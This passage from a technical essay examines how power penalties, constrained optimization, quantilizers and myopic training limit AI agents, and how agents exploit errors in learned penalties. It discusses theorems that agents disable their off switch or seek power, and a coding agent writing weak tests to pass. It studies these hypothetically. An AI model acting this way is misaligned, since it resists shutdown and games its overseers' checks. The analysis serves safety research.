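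If no misjudged plan scores higher than doing nothing, a large λ makes the agent useless instead of harmful. Without C, the agent picks A until λ reaches 6 and does nothing after that. But an agent that does nothing at a very large λ may still exploit errors at a smaller one. If the model estimated C's penalty as 0.1 instead of zero, the agent would pick C from about λ = 1.1 up to λ = 50, and then do nothing.

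### What the AUP experiments found

In the early experiments with attainable utility preservation (AUP), a large penalty coefficient λ led to inaction. In the 2019 gridworlds, the agent usually earned a reward of 1 for reaching a goal and could do damage on the way, for example by irreversibly pushing a crate into a corner. Turner and colleagues divided each penalty by the total attainable utility the agent would have if it did nothing. Reaching the goal ended the episode, which reduced the attainable utility of every auxiliary goal to zero. The scaled penalty for that step was therefore 1, and the agent's net reward for finishing was 1 − λ, so it never finished when λ was above 1. In the crate task, the agent did the damage again when λ was small.

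Turner and colleagues used λ = 0.67 as their default and suggested that designers could lower λ until the agent behaved effectively, which would reduce the risk of deploying an agent that wasn't cautious enough. This works if the agent is idle at the starting value. In the four-plan example without C, designers who started at λ = 10 would see the agent do nothing, and it would choose A once they went below 6. With C, the agent would already be earning 5 at λ = 10, so the designers would probably conclude that λ was low enough and deploy the agent with its worst plan. To use this advice safely, they would have to check the true penalty of the first thing the agent did.

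In another gridworld, the off-switch problem, raising λ does little to compensate for a badly underestimated penalty. The AUP formula gives disabling the switch a penalty of only 1, which scaling reduces to 1/249, or about 0.004, when staying on is the only auxiliary goal and γ = 0.996. Disabling the switch lets the agent go on to collect 1 − λ at the goal. If we ignore the penalties for its other steps, the agent will disable the switch unless λ is above about 0.996, when reaching the goal is worth almost nothing.

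Turner and colleagues found much the same with 30 random auxiliary rewards. An agent using the learned one-step penalty left the switch alone only when λ was above 1. A smaller λ was enough when the penalty estimate was better. An agent that had a perfect model of the gridworld and compared outcomes up to nine steps ahead left the switch alone at λ = 0.67.

The 2020 experiments in SafeLife come closer to testing whether an agent exploits a learned penalty. The penalty network stayed frozen while λ rose steadily from 0.001 to 0.1, so the agent's incentive to find the network's mistakes grew throughout training. Turner and colleagues measured side effects separately, by how much the agent disturbed patterns of green cells that its reward ignored. In runs on one task with the default settings, the agent earned 98 percent of the unpenalized agent's return with just over half of its side effects.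 The agent became more conservative when λ rose to 0.5 instead of 0.1, and it stopped moving at still larger values. These values of λ aren't comparable with those from the gridworlds, because the SafeLife version didn't scale the penalty.

A separate comparison covered four tasks, including the one in those runs:

| Task | Side effects, relative to no penalty | Reward, relative to no penalty |
|---|---|---|
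| Building patterns, easy version | 28% | Higher |
| Removing red cells | About 75% | About the same |
| Building patterns among more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Building patterns near random sources of new cells | 39% | 111% |

A frozen penalty network under a rising λ therefore still reduced real side effects, by amounts that varied widely between tasks. The inaction at large λ may come partly from the AUP formula, which gives doing nothing a penalty of exactly zero, whatever errors the network makes. For any other action, the penalty is the absolute difference between two imperfect estimates. If the error in that difference is Gaussian with standard deviation s, a completely harmless action gets an average penalty of about 0.8s. At a large enough λ, this error alone makes the penalty for acting outweigh the reward. The error also makes a plan like C, with an estimated penalty of exactly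 zero, less likely.

The experiments don't show how much exploitation occurred at the default setting. The published comparisons track reward and actual side effects, but they don't compare the estimated penalty of the agent's behavior with its true penalty. The network may have missed some of the remaining side effects and detected others whose penalty was outweighed by the reward. The runs also tried only four final values of λ, with a fixed amount of training, so they can't show whether longer training against the same network would have found more of its mistakes.

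One result suggests that errors in the penalty mattered. Turner and colleagues tried auxiliary rewards based on 1-, 4-, 16- or 64-dimensional summaries of the agent's surroundings. More dimensions usually led to more side effects. They also made the rewards harder to learn, so the network's estimates were presumably worse. But changing the number of dimensions also changed what the penalty measured, so the cause is uncertain.

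### When training sets λ automatically

In constrained reinforcement learning, designers choose a limit d on the average penalty and let an algorithm find λ. After each round of training, the algorithm updates

λ ← max(0, λ + η·(measured penalty − d))

where η is a step size. λ, which mathematicians call a Lagrange multiplier, rises as long as the agent is over the limit and falls when it is under. Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, describe this approach for language models that have a learned reward and a learned cost. Ideally, they explain, every response would stay within the limit, but that is hard to achieve with neural networks, so most work limits only the average. For a power penalty, an average limit could permit a very harmful plan if the agent chose it rarely enough.

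A stricter limit can also make the agent more harmful. The table shows the highest-reward mixture of plans in the four-plan example for different limits on the average estimated penalty.

| Limit | Mixture | Average reward | Average true penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A 89%, B 11% | 6.4 | 2 |
| 1 | A 100% | 6 | 1 |
| 0.5 | A 50%, C 50% | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 0 | C 100% | 5 | 10 |

Below 1, the agent can no longer pick A every time, and the most rewarding way to lower its average estimate is to use C.

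Designers might try to avoid this by auditing the agent and updating λ from the true penalty, while the agent's objective still uses the estimated one. But λ can then grow without limit. Suppose the limit on the penalty is 2, the step size is 0.1 and λ starts at zero. The agent picks B, whose true penalty is 8 over the limit, so λ rises to 0.8. The agent then picks A for four rounds, and λ falls to 0.4. The agent picks B again, and λ rises to 1.2. Now the agent picks C, whose true penalty is also 8 over the limit, so λ rises to 2.0. This increase is meant to stop the harm, but it strengthens the agent's preference for C, so the agent keeps picking C and λ keeps rising by 0.8 each round.

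A cap of 0.9 on λ prevents this. The agent then repeats a cycle of five rounds of A and one of B. Its average true penalty is 2.5, which is above the limit of 2 but far below the 10 it would reach by always picking C. A step size of 0.01 would also have kept λ near 0.44 without a cap, but it would not have helped an agent that started with λ above 1.

There is a mathematical reason to expect that λ never needs to be very large. Suppose some safe policy stays under the limit by a margin ρ and earns an average reward of J. Let G(λ) be the highest value of R + λ(d − P) that any policy can achieve. The correct multiplier λ\* is the one that minimizes G, so G(λ\*) is at most G(0), the highest reward available when nothing is penalized. The safe policy alone achieves at least J + λ\*ρ. Combining the two gives

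λ\* ≤ (G(0) − J)/ρ

In *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, Latham and Moharrami (2026) prove this bound on the penalty coefficient λ for an objective that also includes a KL penalty. They also give a version that designers can calculate from learned rewards. An algorithm that keeps λ below the bound loses nothing if its estimates are correct.

With wrong estimates, though, the bound may be too high to prevent exploitation. In the four-plan example with a limit of 2, A is safe by a margin of 1 and earns 6, while B earns 10, so λ\* is at most 4. The correct value of λ\* is 0.44, and C beats A at any coefficient above 1. A cap of 4 would stop the coefficient from growing endlessly, but the agent could still settle on C.

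Latham and Moharrami also show that if the learned constraint score is wrong by at most ε on every response, their bound on the reward lost through learning contains a term equal to ε times the cap. Here ε is the largest error on any response, so in the four-plan example it would be 10, because of C, and the guarantee would be worthless. They propose tightening the limit by ε, so that policies meet the true limit whenever the error bound holds. With ε = 10 and a limit of 2, no policy could meet the tighter limit.

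In one simulation, a safety score and a helpfulness score were learned from about 74,000 comparisons of chatbot answers. The algorithm then maximized safety subject to a minimum level of helpfulness, with the penalty coefficient capped at 100. The average shortfall in helpfulness dropped from 0.24 to almost zero. Because the same learned scores were used to measure the outcome, the simulation shows that the algorithm can meet a learned limit but doesn't test whether it exploits the scores' errors.

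### Stopping at a target

In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) used constraints to deal directly with the exploitation of rewards, rather than penalties. They trained GPT-2, a small language model, to continue everyday conversations using two rewards. One measured how closely the wording matched a human reply, and the other used a learned classifier to check whether the reply had the same intent as the human one, such as asking a question. They used an average of six other measures of text quality as the true objective.

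They first trained agents on each reward alone. Quality rose and then fell as the reward increased, and they called the reward level at the peak a proxy point. They then trained agents to bring both rewards to their proxy points while otherwise staying close to the starting model, using Lagrange multipliers to adjust the weight on each reward during training. Two versions of this method produced better text than training with fixed weights. One of them was also more stable than fixed weights when training lasted three times as long. A third version, which maximized both rewards subject to ceilings, did less well, probably because its training was unstable.

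The targets had to be accurate. When Moskovitz and colleagues set them 10 percent too low, quality improved faster at first but leveled off sooner, and when the targets were 10 percent too high, the agent pushed the rewards past the point where they were useful. Finding the proxy points took 10 training runs with repeated measurements of true quality. A search method could find good targets within a single run of twice the normal length, but it also needed measurements of true quality.

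The equivalent for a penalty would be to stop lowering the estimate once the true penalty stops falling. In the four-plan example, that point is an estimated penalty of 1. An agent with exactly that target would always pick A, whereas an agent that tried to reach zero would pick C. No one seems to have tested such a target for a power penalty. Designers would have to know roughly how much impact the task needs, and an agent could still meet the target by mixing harmful plans, some with high estimates and some with low ones.

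Moskovitz and colleagues also bounded their multipliers, because noisy training made them unstable. They passed each multiplier through a sigmoid, which keeps it between 0 and 1, or through a similar function that ranges from −1 to 1 when the agent had to hit a target exactly. Negative values push a reward back down when it overshoots the target.

Bounding a multiplier this way doesn't necessarily cap λ. In the sigmoid version with a single penalty, a weight of w on the penalty leaves 1 − w for the reward, which is equivalent to λ = w/(1 − w). λ is therefore 1 at w = 0.5, 9 at w = 0.9 and 99 at w = 0.99. To keep λ below 1 in the four-plan example, designers would have to keep w below 0.5, even though the sigmoid allows w to reach almost 1.

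Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* that these ceilings are too cautious. They say that limits on learned reward, like KL penalties, keep the agent near its starting model because they ignore where the reward model is reliable. Their method learns which tokens could appear next in the reward model's training data, called supported tokens, and gives every other token the lowest possible value. In their tests, the reward model ranked pairs of answers correctly about 76 percent of the time when the agent's answer contained only supported tokens and 58 percent of the time otherwise, compared with 50 percent for random guessing.

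A similar rule for penalties would assign the highest penalty to any plan unlike those the penalty model learned from. If C were such a plan and got an estimate of 10, the agent would pick A at any λ between 0.44 and 6, so designers would have much more room for error in choosing λ. But the rule would also penalize harmless new plans and, like other tests for unusual behavior, could miss a gradual gain in power.

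### Adjusting λ from observed harm

Overman and Bayati developed a method that adjusts λ while the agent is in use. It assumes that the agent always has a safe baseline action, such as doing nothing or deferring to a person. Several evaluators score each available action, and the estimated penalty is the total difference between their scores for that action and for the baseline. After the agent acts, the designers observe a loss ℓ between 0 and 1, where 0 means no harm. The method then updates

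λ ← λ + η·(ℓ − α)

where α is the average loss the designers are willing to accept. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.1, a loss of 1 raises λ by 0.095 and a harmless action lowers it by 0.005. λ therefore stays level if there are 19 harmless actions for every harmful one.

Adding up the updates shows why the method controls harm. After T actions, the average loss equals α plus the total change in λ divided by ηT. If λ stays bounded, the second term shrinks toward zero as T grows. λ stays bounded if the agent always takes the baseline action once λ reaches some level, because losses then stop and λ falls. If that level is 1, λ starts at zero, and η = 0.1, the average loss can exceed α by at most 0.11 after 100 actions and 0.011 after 1,000. The guarantee holds even if an adversary chooses the situations the agent faces.

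But it requires every action other than the baseline to have a positive estimated penalty. In the four-plan example, C's estimate is zero, so no value of λ can make doing nothing score higher than C. Once λ passed 1, the agent would keep picking C and λ would keep rising, just as in constrained training. If λ reaches a cap and harm continues, the penalty model is probably missing something, and stopping the agent would be safer than raising λ further.

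Overman and Bayati calculate how large λ must be to prevent all harmful actions. Let B be the most that any action's reward exceeds the baseline's (a number, not the plan called B), and let κ be the smallest estimated penalty of any harmful action. The agent is safe whenever λ is at least B/κ, because the penalty then cancels any possible gain from harm. If the evaluators' errors add up to at most σ, the penalty can be wrong by up to 2σ, since it compares two scores. The safe threshold is then at most

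B/(κ\* − 2σ)

where κ\* is the value κ would have without errors. Suppose that B and κ\* are both 10.

| Total error σ | Safe threshold for λ |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 5 |
| 4.9 | 50 |
| 5 or more | No guaranteed threshold |

Here λ should be larger when the estimate is worse, whereas with C it should be smaller. The formula covers harmful actions that the evaluators penalize too little but still penalize, so a large enough λ can make all of these actions score below the baseline. If an error could reduce a penalty to zero, as happens with C, the formula gives no threshold.

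Even when a safe threshold exists, it may leave the agent with nothing useful to do. A earns 6 with an estimated penalty of 1, so it beats doing nothing only while λ is below 6. In this example, a total error above about 4.2 could push the safe threshold past 6, and the agent would then be safe only because it did nothing.

Overman and Bayati tested the method on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text games in which players can get ahead by lying, stealing or hurting people. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated each action by how much it would help win the game. Five copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, each scored the actions for one ethical concern, such as honesty or fairness. The baseline was the action with the fewest violations. The table shows averages over 10 runs of 100 steps in each of two games.

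| Setting | Violations, *Hero of Kendrickstone* | Reward | Violations, *Pendragon Rising* | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0 | 21.5% | 54.0 | 30.0% | 435 |
| Target 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 | 12.0% | 343 |
| Target 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 | 8.2% | 332 |
| Target 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 | 6.1% | 316 |
| Always the baseline | 0% | 35.0 | 0% | 250 |

Violations ended up close to the targets, and the small excess at the 5 percent target is well within what the theorem allows after 100 steps. A 15 percent target did not reduce reward in the first game but reduced it by about a fifth in the second. In the first game, λ's average peak ranged from 0.49 to 0.82 and was higher for stricter targets, so there was no sign of a runaway increase. The weaker models also held violations near the target in a coding test with a deliberately adversarial agent.

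These penalties came from models' ethical judgments, not from estimates of attainable utility. Separate calls to Sonnet 4.5 decided which actions were violations, so the observed losses were model judgments too. The results therefore show that the method can control the harm a judge reports, but they can't show how much harm the judge missed.

A gridworld experiment in the same paper compares the method with AUP. An agent had to cross a grid where animals were plentiful in summer and scarce in winter, and entering an occupied cell counted as harm. Both methods used the same AUP-style penalty, but one kept λ fixed at 0.2 while the other adjusted it. Violation rates were almost equal, at 22.5 percent for the fixed λ and 22.9 percent for the adjusted one. The adjusted version earned a reward of 70, compared with 62 for the fixed one, and its violation rate varied much less between runs.

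Shorter runs on identical grids show where the difference came from. Over 70 steps in summer, the adjusted agent harmed 61 animals and the fixed one 88. In winter, the adjusted agent harmed more animals than the fixed one (55 compared with 19) but also visited more cells (36 compared with 19). Overman and Bayati consider this a good trade, since each risky step does less harm in winter. However, the loss recorded only whether a step harmed any animals, not how many, so the method could not weigh one large harm against several small ones. They also calculated the auxiliary Q-values instead of training a network to estimate them, so the experiment tests the choice of λ but not how well the method handles errors in a learned penalty.

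The method's main requirement is that designers observe true losses, though Overman and Bayati show that it tolerates some imperfections. The effect of random errors that average zero shrinks as the agent takes more actions, but the effect of a consistent bias doesn't. If a judge misses half of all violations, a target violation rate of 1 percent allows a true rate of 2 percent. The effect of delays also shrinks, but this can take a long time. If an agent makes 1,000 decisions a day and each loss takes 30 days to appear, the bound on its average loss after a year is about 8 percentage points higher than it would be with immediate feedback.

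Both problems could be severe for power penalties. An agent's gains in access or influence might look harmless until it uses them, and by then the designers may be unable to change λ. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that their method is poorly suited to extremely rare catastrophes. With a target of one violation in a million decisions, each safe decision lowers λ by a millionth of the step size and only a violation raises it, so if λ were too low, the method would not raise it until after the first catastrophe.

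## Does an agent that optimizes less still seek power?

An agent that optimizes less may still seek power, because power is useful for many goals whether or not the agent pursues them to the limit. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) gives the example of self-preservation: an agent has at least some power to pursue its goals if it survives, and none if it doesn't. Designers who limit optimization may therefore still need a power penalty, and so still have to estimate power.

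*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) proved that, for agents that maximize reward perfectly in MDPs with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to avoid shutdown and keep options open. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Alexander Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, 2022) dropped the assumption of perfect maximization. It found that the result depends on retargetability, which roughly means that changing the agent's goal can redirect it from one kind of outcome to another.

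### Counting goals

Suppose an agent can either let its operators shut it down or disable its off switch and then choose one of three tasks, sorting, packing or cleaning. The four outcomes, shutdown and the three tasks, have rewards of 10, 6, 3 and 0 in one of 24 possible orders. Shutdown has the highest reward in 6 of these orders, so an agent that maximizes reward disables the switch in the other 18.

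Swapping rewards gives the same three-to-one ratio. In each of the six orders that favor shutdown, we can swap shutdown's reward with the reward for sorting, packing or cleaning. These 18 swaps produce 18 different orders, all of which favor disabling the switch.

Turner and Tadepalli generalize this argument. Let θ be the setting that determines the agent's goal, such as a list of rewards, and let p(X | θ) be the probability that the agent brings about an outcome in the set X. A decision rule is n-retargetable from a set S to a set L if n permutations of θ meet two conditions. First, each permutation turns every setting that makes S more likely than L into an allowed setting that makes L more likely than S. Second, no two permutations turn settings that favor S into the same new setting.

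Each setting that favors S therefore has n partners that favor L, and no partner is counted twice. So among all the rearrangements of any θ, at least n times as many favor L as favor S. The theorem does not cover an agent that accepts shutdown whatever its rewards, because changing its goal cannot redirect it.

### Weaker decision rules

This argument doesn't require the agent to pick the best option, and Turner and Tadepalli prove the same n-to-one ratio for several weaker rules. One is satisficing, where the agent picks at random among all options that are good enough. Another is Boltzmann rationality, where the agent picks each option with probability proportional to exp(reward/T), and a higher temperature T makes it less sensitive to reward. The ratio also holds for agents that draw a few options uniformly at random and keep the best, for agents that minimize reward, and for agents that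 follow any other rule that depends only on the options' expected rewards.

The table applies some of these rules to the 24 orders. The quantilizer in the table uses a uniform base distribution, which gives all four outcomes the same probability.

| Decision rule | Orders where shutdown is likelier | Ties | Orders where staying on is likelier | Chance of staying on when shutdown has the highest reward |
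|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizer | 6 | 0 | 18 | 0% |
| Boltzmann, T = 5 | 6 | 0 | 18 | 45% |
| Satisficer that accepts rewards of 5 or more | 0 | 12 | 12 | 50% |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.5 | 0 | 12 | 12 | 50% |
| Boltzmann, T = 10 | 0 | 0 | 24 | 61% |
| Random choice of outcome | 0 | 0 | 24 | 75% |

Averaged over all 24 orders, every rule in the table disables the switch exactly 75 percent of the time, so weaker optimization doesn't lower this average. The rules respond only to the outcomes' rewards, and each outcome has each reward equally often, so each outcome is chosen a quarter of the time.

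Optimizing less changes which goals lead the agent to stay on. A maximizer whose goal favors shutdown always accepts it. A Boltzmann-rational agent with the same goal and a temperature of 10 disables the switch 61 percent of the time, because its choices depend less on its goal and most available outcomes involve staying on.

### Why the base distribution matters

For quantilizers, the theorem also requires that the agent choose from a finite set of options, each a probability distribution over outcomes, and that the base distribution be uniform over those options. As with the other rules, the larger set must contain n copies of the smaller one. Each copy comes from a relabeling that only swaps pairs of outcomes and turns the smaller set into part of the larger one. Each relabeling must also leave the other copies and the full set of options unchanged. In the example, the relabelings swap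 shutdown with sorting, packing or cleaning. Under these conditions, the n-to-one ratio holds for any q above 0 and up to 1.

A base policy that designers trusted would not be uniform. For example, one that imitates workers who almost never tamper with switches might give shutdown a probability of 97 percent and each of the other outcomes 1 percent.

| q | Orders where staying on is likelier | Average chance of staying on | Highest chance in any order |
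|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (base policy) | 0 | 3% | 3% |
| 0.1 | 0 | 15% | 30% |
| 0.05 | 6 | 30% | 60% |
| 0.03 | 12 | 50% | 100% |
| 0.01 | 18 | 75% | 100% |

Limiting optimization now helps a great deal at q = 0.1, where the agent is more likely to accept shutdown in all 24 orders. The quantilizer's 1/q cap limits the chance of disabling the switch to at most 0.03/0.1, or 30 percent, whatever the rewards. At q = 0.01, the cap no longer restricts anything, and the agent disables the switch in the same 18 orders as the maximizer.

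A KL penalty also uses the base policy, but how much protection it gives depends on the size of the rewards. With a uniform base policy, the best policy under a KL penalty is Boltzmann-rational with temperature β, so the counting result applies to it. With the imitative base policy, and shutdown earning the lowest reward, the agent's chance of staying on is about 11 percent at β = 5 but over 99 percent at β = 1. Multiplying all the rewards by five would have the same effect as lowering β from 5 to 1, but it would not affect a quantilizer.

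The base probability of gaining power can also understate the risk. Suppose that 1 percent of a base policy's plans complete a difficult task, and that a tenth of those plans gain power, while no other plans do. Only 1 plan in 1,000 gains power. But if designers rerun the agent until it completes the task, the plan they end up with has a 10 percent chance of gaining power.

### Agents that can't find powerful plans

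An agent following one of the rules in the counting argument chooses among outcomes that it already knows how to bring about. This differs from taking random actions, which Turner and Tadepalli compare to turning a steering wheel at random instead of picking a random destination and driving there. An agent that acts at random will seldom complete the long series of steps that gaining power usually takes.

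They illustrate the difference with Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple full of traps. Far more game screens are possible after 1,000 steps if the player leaves the first room. A planner that can reach any of these screens, and is rewarded for the one it ends on, will leave the room under most reward functions. DQN, a version of Q-learning that uses a deep neural network, explores too poorly to get out, so changing the reward can't make it leave. An algorithm that could explore three more rooms might end up with a sword as well as a key. If it stayed in the first room because keys were worth more, swapping the two rewards would send it out to get the sword.

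Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better algorithms are generally more retargetable, because people want systems that can do many different tasks. Early stopping, or a search that examines only a few plans, could therefore keep an agent from discovering how to seek power. This protection lasts only while the agent is bad at finding power-seeking plans, and better exploration would weaken it even if the designers never changed the stopping rule.

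### What the counting argument leaves out

The theorem counts settings in which one set of outcomes is more likely than another, by any margin. It doesn't measure the size of that margin or how much power the agent gains. An agent that stayed on for an extra minute would count the same as one that took over a company. The theorem also gives every permutation of the rewards equal weight, although training doesn't produce goals by shuffling rewards. Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge that their results don't prove anyone will build agents that seek power over the world. They add that the results are no cause for concern if an agent shares human interests, and don't apply if its decisions aren't retargetable.

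David Thorstad develops both objections in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. Thorstad criticizes the 2021 theorem but expects much of the criticism to apply to the theorems that extend it. In one example, a person values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two values would produce a robber, but we learn little from this about how the person will behave, or even about how easily they could have turned out differently. Adding blackmail and murder to the options creates many more permutations of the values that favor crime, but it doesn't make the person more likely to commit a crime.

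Thorstad also shows that the count depends on how one divides the outcomes. Designers could replace the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it does things like counting sheep. If ten harmless outcomes replaced shutdown in the example, and all thirteen outcomes had different rewards, a maximizer would choose a harmless one in 77 percent of orders. If adding harmless states worked on real agents, the danger would be easy to fix. If it failed because a sophisticated agent would see that those states were much alike, then the number of states was never a good guide to what agents would do.

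Thorstad points out that most people want money, but few would rob a bank to get it, and fewer still want to rule the world. Showing that power is useful for an agent's goals doesn't show that the agent would pursue it regardless of the harm to others.

Turner has also become critical of this work. In a May 2023 note on a post explaining the earlier results, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, Turner says the post's narrow claims are correct but calls it "practically irrelevant to alignment" because it gives an unrealistic picture of what rewards do in training. Turner adds that the 2022 paper treats rewards more realistically. But in a 2024 essay, *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Turner calls both papers "irrelevant counting arguments" and regrets spending thousands of hours on theorems about power-seeking.

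The essay mainly disputes the argument that more possible AIs scheme against people than don't, so training will probably produce ones that do. It borrows Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope's counterexample of a neural network that learns to add four-digit numbers. Nearly all the functions that fit the training problems give wrong answers to new ones, yet trained networks usually get new problems right. Predicting what training will produce requires knowing how much of the network's parameter space leads to each kind of behavior, which is much harder than counting functions. Turner still worries about people turning AIs into agents and giving them large projects, and agrees in a reply below the essay that training for a very long time on rewards for outcomes could be a very bad idea.

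These objections greatly weaken the claim that most agents will seek power, but they don't support the idea that weaker optimization would prevent power-seeking. If training reliably gave agents goals that favored shutdown, the safety would come from those goals. The example suggests that such an agent could be safer if it followed its goal closely.

### Why a penalty and a limit have different jobs

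A power penalty changes which outcomes score well. If designers subtract more than 10 from each outcome that requires disabling the switch, shutdown scores highest in all 24 orders. The counting argument then fails, because rearranging the rewards doesn't move the penalty to other outcomes. A limit on optimization leaves the scores unchanged, so without a penalty, disabling the switch still scores highest in 18 of the 24 orders. The limit only restricts how far the agent can pursue the highest score.

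The limit becomes useful when the penalty has errors. Suppose the penalty model correctly penalizes disabling the switch to sort or pack, but gives no penalty for disabling it to clean. The table shows the average chance that the agent disables the switch, using the base policy that accepts shutdown 97 percent of the time.

| Penalty | Maximizer | Quantilizer, q = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 30% |
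| Misses cleaning | 50% | 10% |
| Correct | 0% | 0% |

The faulty penalty removes two of the three ways to benefit from disabling the switch, and the quantilizer limits how often the agent uses the remaining one. The two together do better than either alone. With no penalty, the agent's safety depends entirely on how rarely the base policy gains power. If the base policy disabled the switch 30 percent of the time, split equally among the three tasks, a quantilizer with q = 0.05 would do no better than the maximizer in any row of the table.

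## How much usefulness do these limits cost, and is the price worth paying?

One can judge a limit by comparing the agent's true reward and true penalty with those of the base policy and of an agent that maximizes the proxy objective freely. In the four-plan example, R − 2P combines reward and penalty into one score. The base policy averages 1.13 and plan A, the best of the four, scores 4, so an agent can improve on the base policy by at most 2.87. The table shows how much of that improvement each method achieves at its best setting.

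| Agent | Reward | True penalty | R − 2P | Share of possible improvement | What designers need to know |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 2.47 | 0.67 | 1.13 | 0% | That its behavior is acceptable |
| Maximizer, λ = 2 | 5.00 | 10.00 | −15.00 | Large loss | That no estimate is badly wrong |
| KL penalty, β = 1.4 | 5.47 | 1.35 | 2.76 | 57% | A safe base policy and a bound on the errors' tails |
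| Quantilizer, q = 0.38 | 5.97 | 1.24 | 3.50 | 83% | A safe base policy and how rarely it does serious harm |
| Early stopping of search, best of 5 | 5.40 | 1.35 | 2.70 | 55% | A held-out measure of true penalty |
| Early stopping of training, θ = 79° | 2.38 | 0.59 | 1.20 | 3% | The angle between the true and proxy objectives |
| Maximizer, λ between 0.44 and 1 | 6.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 | 100% | A suitable λ |

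The maximizer at λ = 2 earns less reward than every limited agent except the one that stops training early, because the exploit it picks yields less reward than A. The limited agents do earn less than an agent with perfect penalty estimates, which would always pick A.

The stopping rule for training loses almost all usefulness because it protects against every true objective within 79 degrees of the proxy. The cap on λ doesn't appear to reduce usefulness, but it offers no protection outside its window. A quantilizer is less sensitive to its exact setting, since any q between 0.1 and 0.5 scores at least 2.1.

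In experiments, the loss of usefulness has varied widely. When Laidlaw and colleagues used χ² divergence to limit how far their agents' state-action occupancy could move from the base policy's, the agents achieved about 86 percent of the possible improvement over that policy in glucose monitoring but only 11 percent in pandemic mitigation. The average loss of reward was 10 to 44 percent with Karwowski and colleagues' stopping rule and about 27 percent with Overman and Bayati's strictest target.

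### When useful plans are as rare as exploits

The limits work well in the example because A is 37 times as common as C under the base policy. Suppose instead that A's base probability is 1 percent, the same as C's, and that D (doing nothing) has 96 percent. The table shows the best score each method can reach at any setting, with the same stopping rule for training as before.

| Agent | A at 37% | A at 1% |
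|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 1.13 | −0.31 |
| KL penalty | 2.76 | −0.26 |
| Quantilizer | 3.50 | −0.11 |
| Best of n | 2.70 | −0.22 |
| Early stopping of training | 1.20 | −0.24 |
| Maximizer, λ between 0.44 and 1 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Always doing nothing | 0 | 0 |

With A this rare, every agent that depends on the base policy does worse than one that does nothing. Their best settings barely depart from the base policy (β ≈ 12, q = 0.98, n = 2). Agents that kept the old settings would do even worse, scoring −3.1 with the KL penalty, −0.5 with the best of five and −0.3 with the quantilizer.

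*GARDO* (2025), a paper on training image generators, explains that if two outputs are equally likely under the base policy, the KL term cancels out of the ratio of their probabilities, so only the learned score affects which one the agent favors. C scores one point more than A, so the agent picks C exp(1/β) times as often. A quantilizer that has narrowed its choice to A and C picks them equally often, but A would have to be at least 3.75 times as common as C for the quantilizer to match doing nothing.

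The same problem arises whenever developers want an agent to outperform its base policy. Suppose people complete a task in 1 of every 100 attempts. A quantilizer that completes it half the time must be able to make some plans at least 50 times as likely as people do, and it could then make a catastrophe 50 times as likely too. If people succeed once in a million attempts, the factor is 500,000, and the guarantee is almost worthless.

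A lot of valuable work consists of routine decisions. An agent that handles invoices or fixes routine bugs can be useful because it is fast and cheap, even if a competent person would often make the same decisions. Limiting how strongly such an agent optimizes may reduce its usefulness only slightly.

The cap on λ is the exception in the table because it does not depend on how common plans are. This helps only if the model ranks A above C at a coefficient that also rules out B.

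### Is a uniform limit too expensive?

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind don't expect quantilizers and satisficers to be worth the loss of performance, because these designs restrict an agent's planning and execution uniformly. The paper discusses them among agent designs that could prevent misbehavior even when overseers fail to detect it during training. Both are based on the idea that finding an exploit takes more optimization than finding the intended behavior.

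Shah and colleagues' strongest point is that a limit makes the agent "uniformly" worse. Most of an agent's decisions give it no chance to gain power, so making it worse at all of them is a wasteful way to make it safer in a few. However, Shah and colleagues expect this but give no measurements. The loss can also be small when good plans are common, as the four-plan example shows.

Defenders of mild optimization, such as Jessica Taylor, who proposed quantilizers, accept some loss of usefulness in return for a guarantee that holds however badly the penalty model ranks the plans. Restricting only the dangerous decisions would sacrifice less usefulness, but designers would have to know which decisions those were, and an estimator that misses a new way of gaining power probably won't flag the decision that leads to it. The guarantee is limited, however, because it compares the agent with the base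 policy and so is not very informative about tasks that the base policy almost never completes. These are probably the tasks where DeepMind's researchers worry most about lost performance.

Shah and colleagues are more hopeful about limiting the kind of optimization. One option is to train an agent to act as if it were uncertain about the world, for instance by preparing for whichever situation would leave it furthest from the best possible result. They expect the purest versions of this to sacrifice a lot of usefulness too, but think researchers can improve on them.

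Another option is to limit how far ahead the agent has a reason to plan. Suppose a coding agent writes tests and then writes code to pass them. If training rewards the final result, the agent can learn to write weak tests that its later code will pass easily. In myopic training, the reward for a step doesn't depend on anything beyond a short horizon, so the agent gains nothing from preparing an exploit for later. The reward comes from an overseer, who rates each step by how sensible it looks. The overseer doesn't have to notice that a weak test is exploitable, as long as the test doesn't look especially useful.

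A short planning horizon may work better against power-seeking than against many other problems. Access or money gained today usually becomes useful many steps later, so a short horizon removes much of the incentive to acquire it, and no one has to estimate its value. But the agent also loses its incentive to make useful long-term plans unless the overseer recognizes and rewards them.

A short horizon doesn't guarantee safety either. *MONA* (2025), which developed this combination of myopic training and approval, describes adjusting the horizon as a way to trade safety against performance. It acknowledges that even a perfectly optimized myopic agent might carry out a long exploit. If the first half of the exploit happens to earn a high reward within the horizon, the agent can reach that point by accident and then needs only a few more steps. A longer horizon doesn't always raise reward, so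 the right length can be hard to choose.

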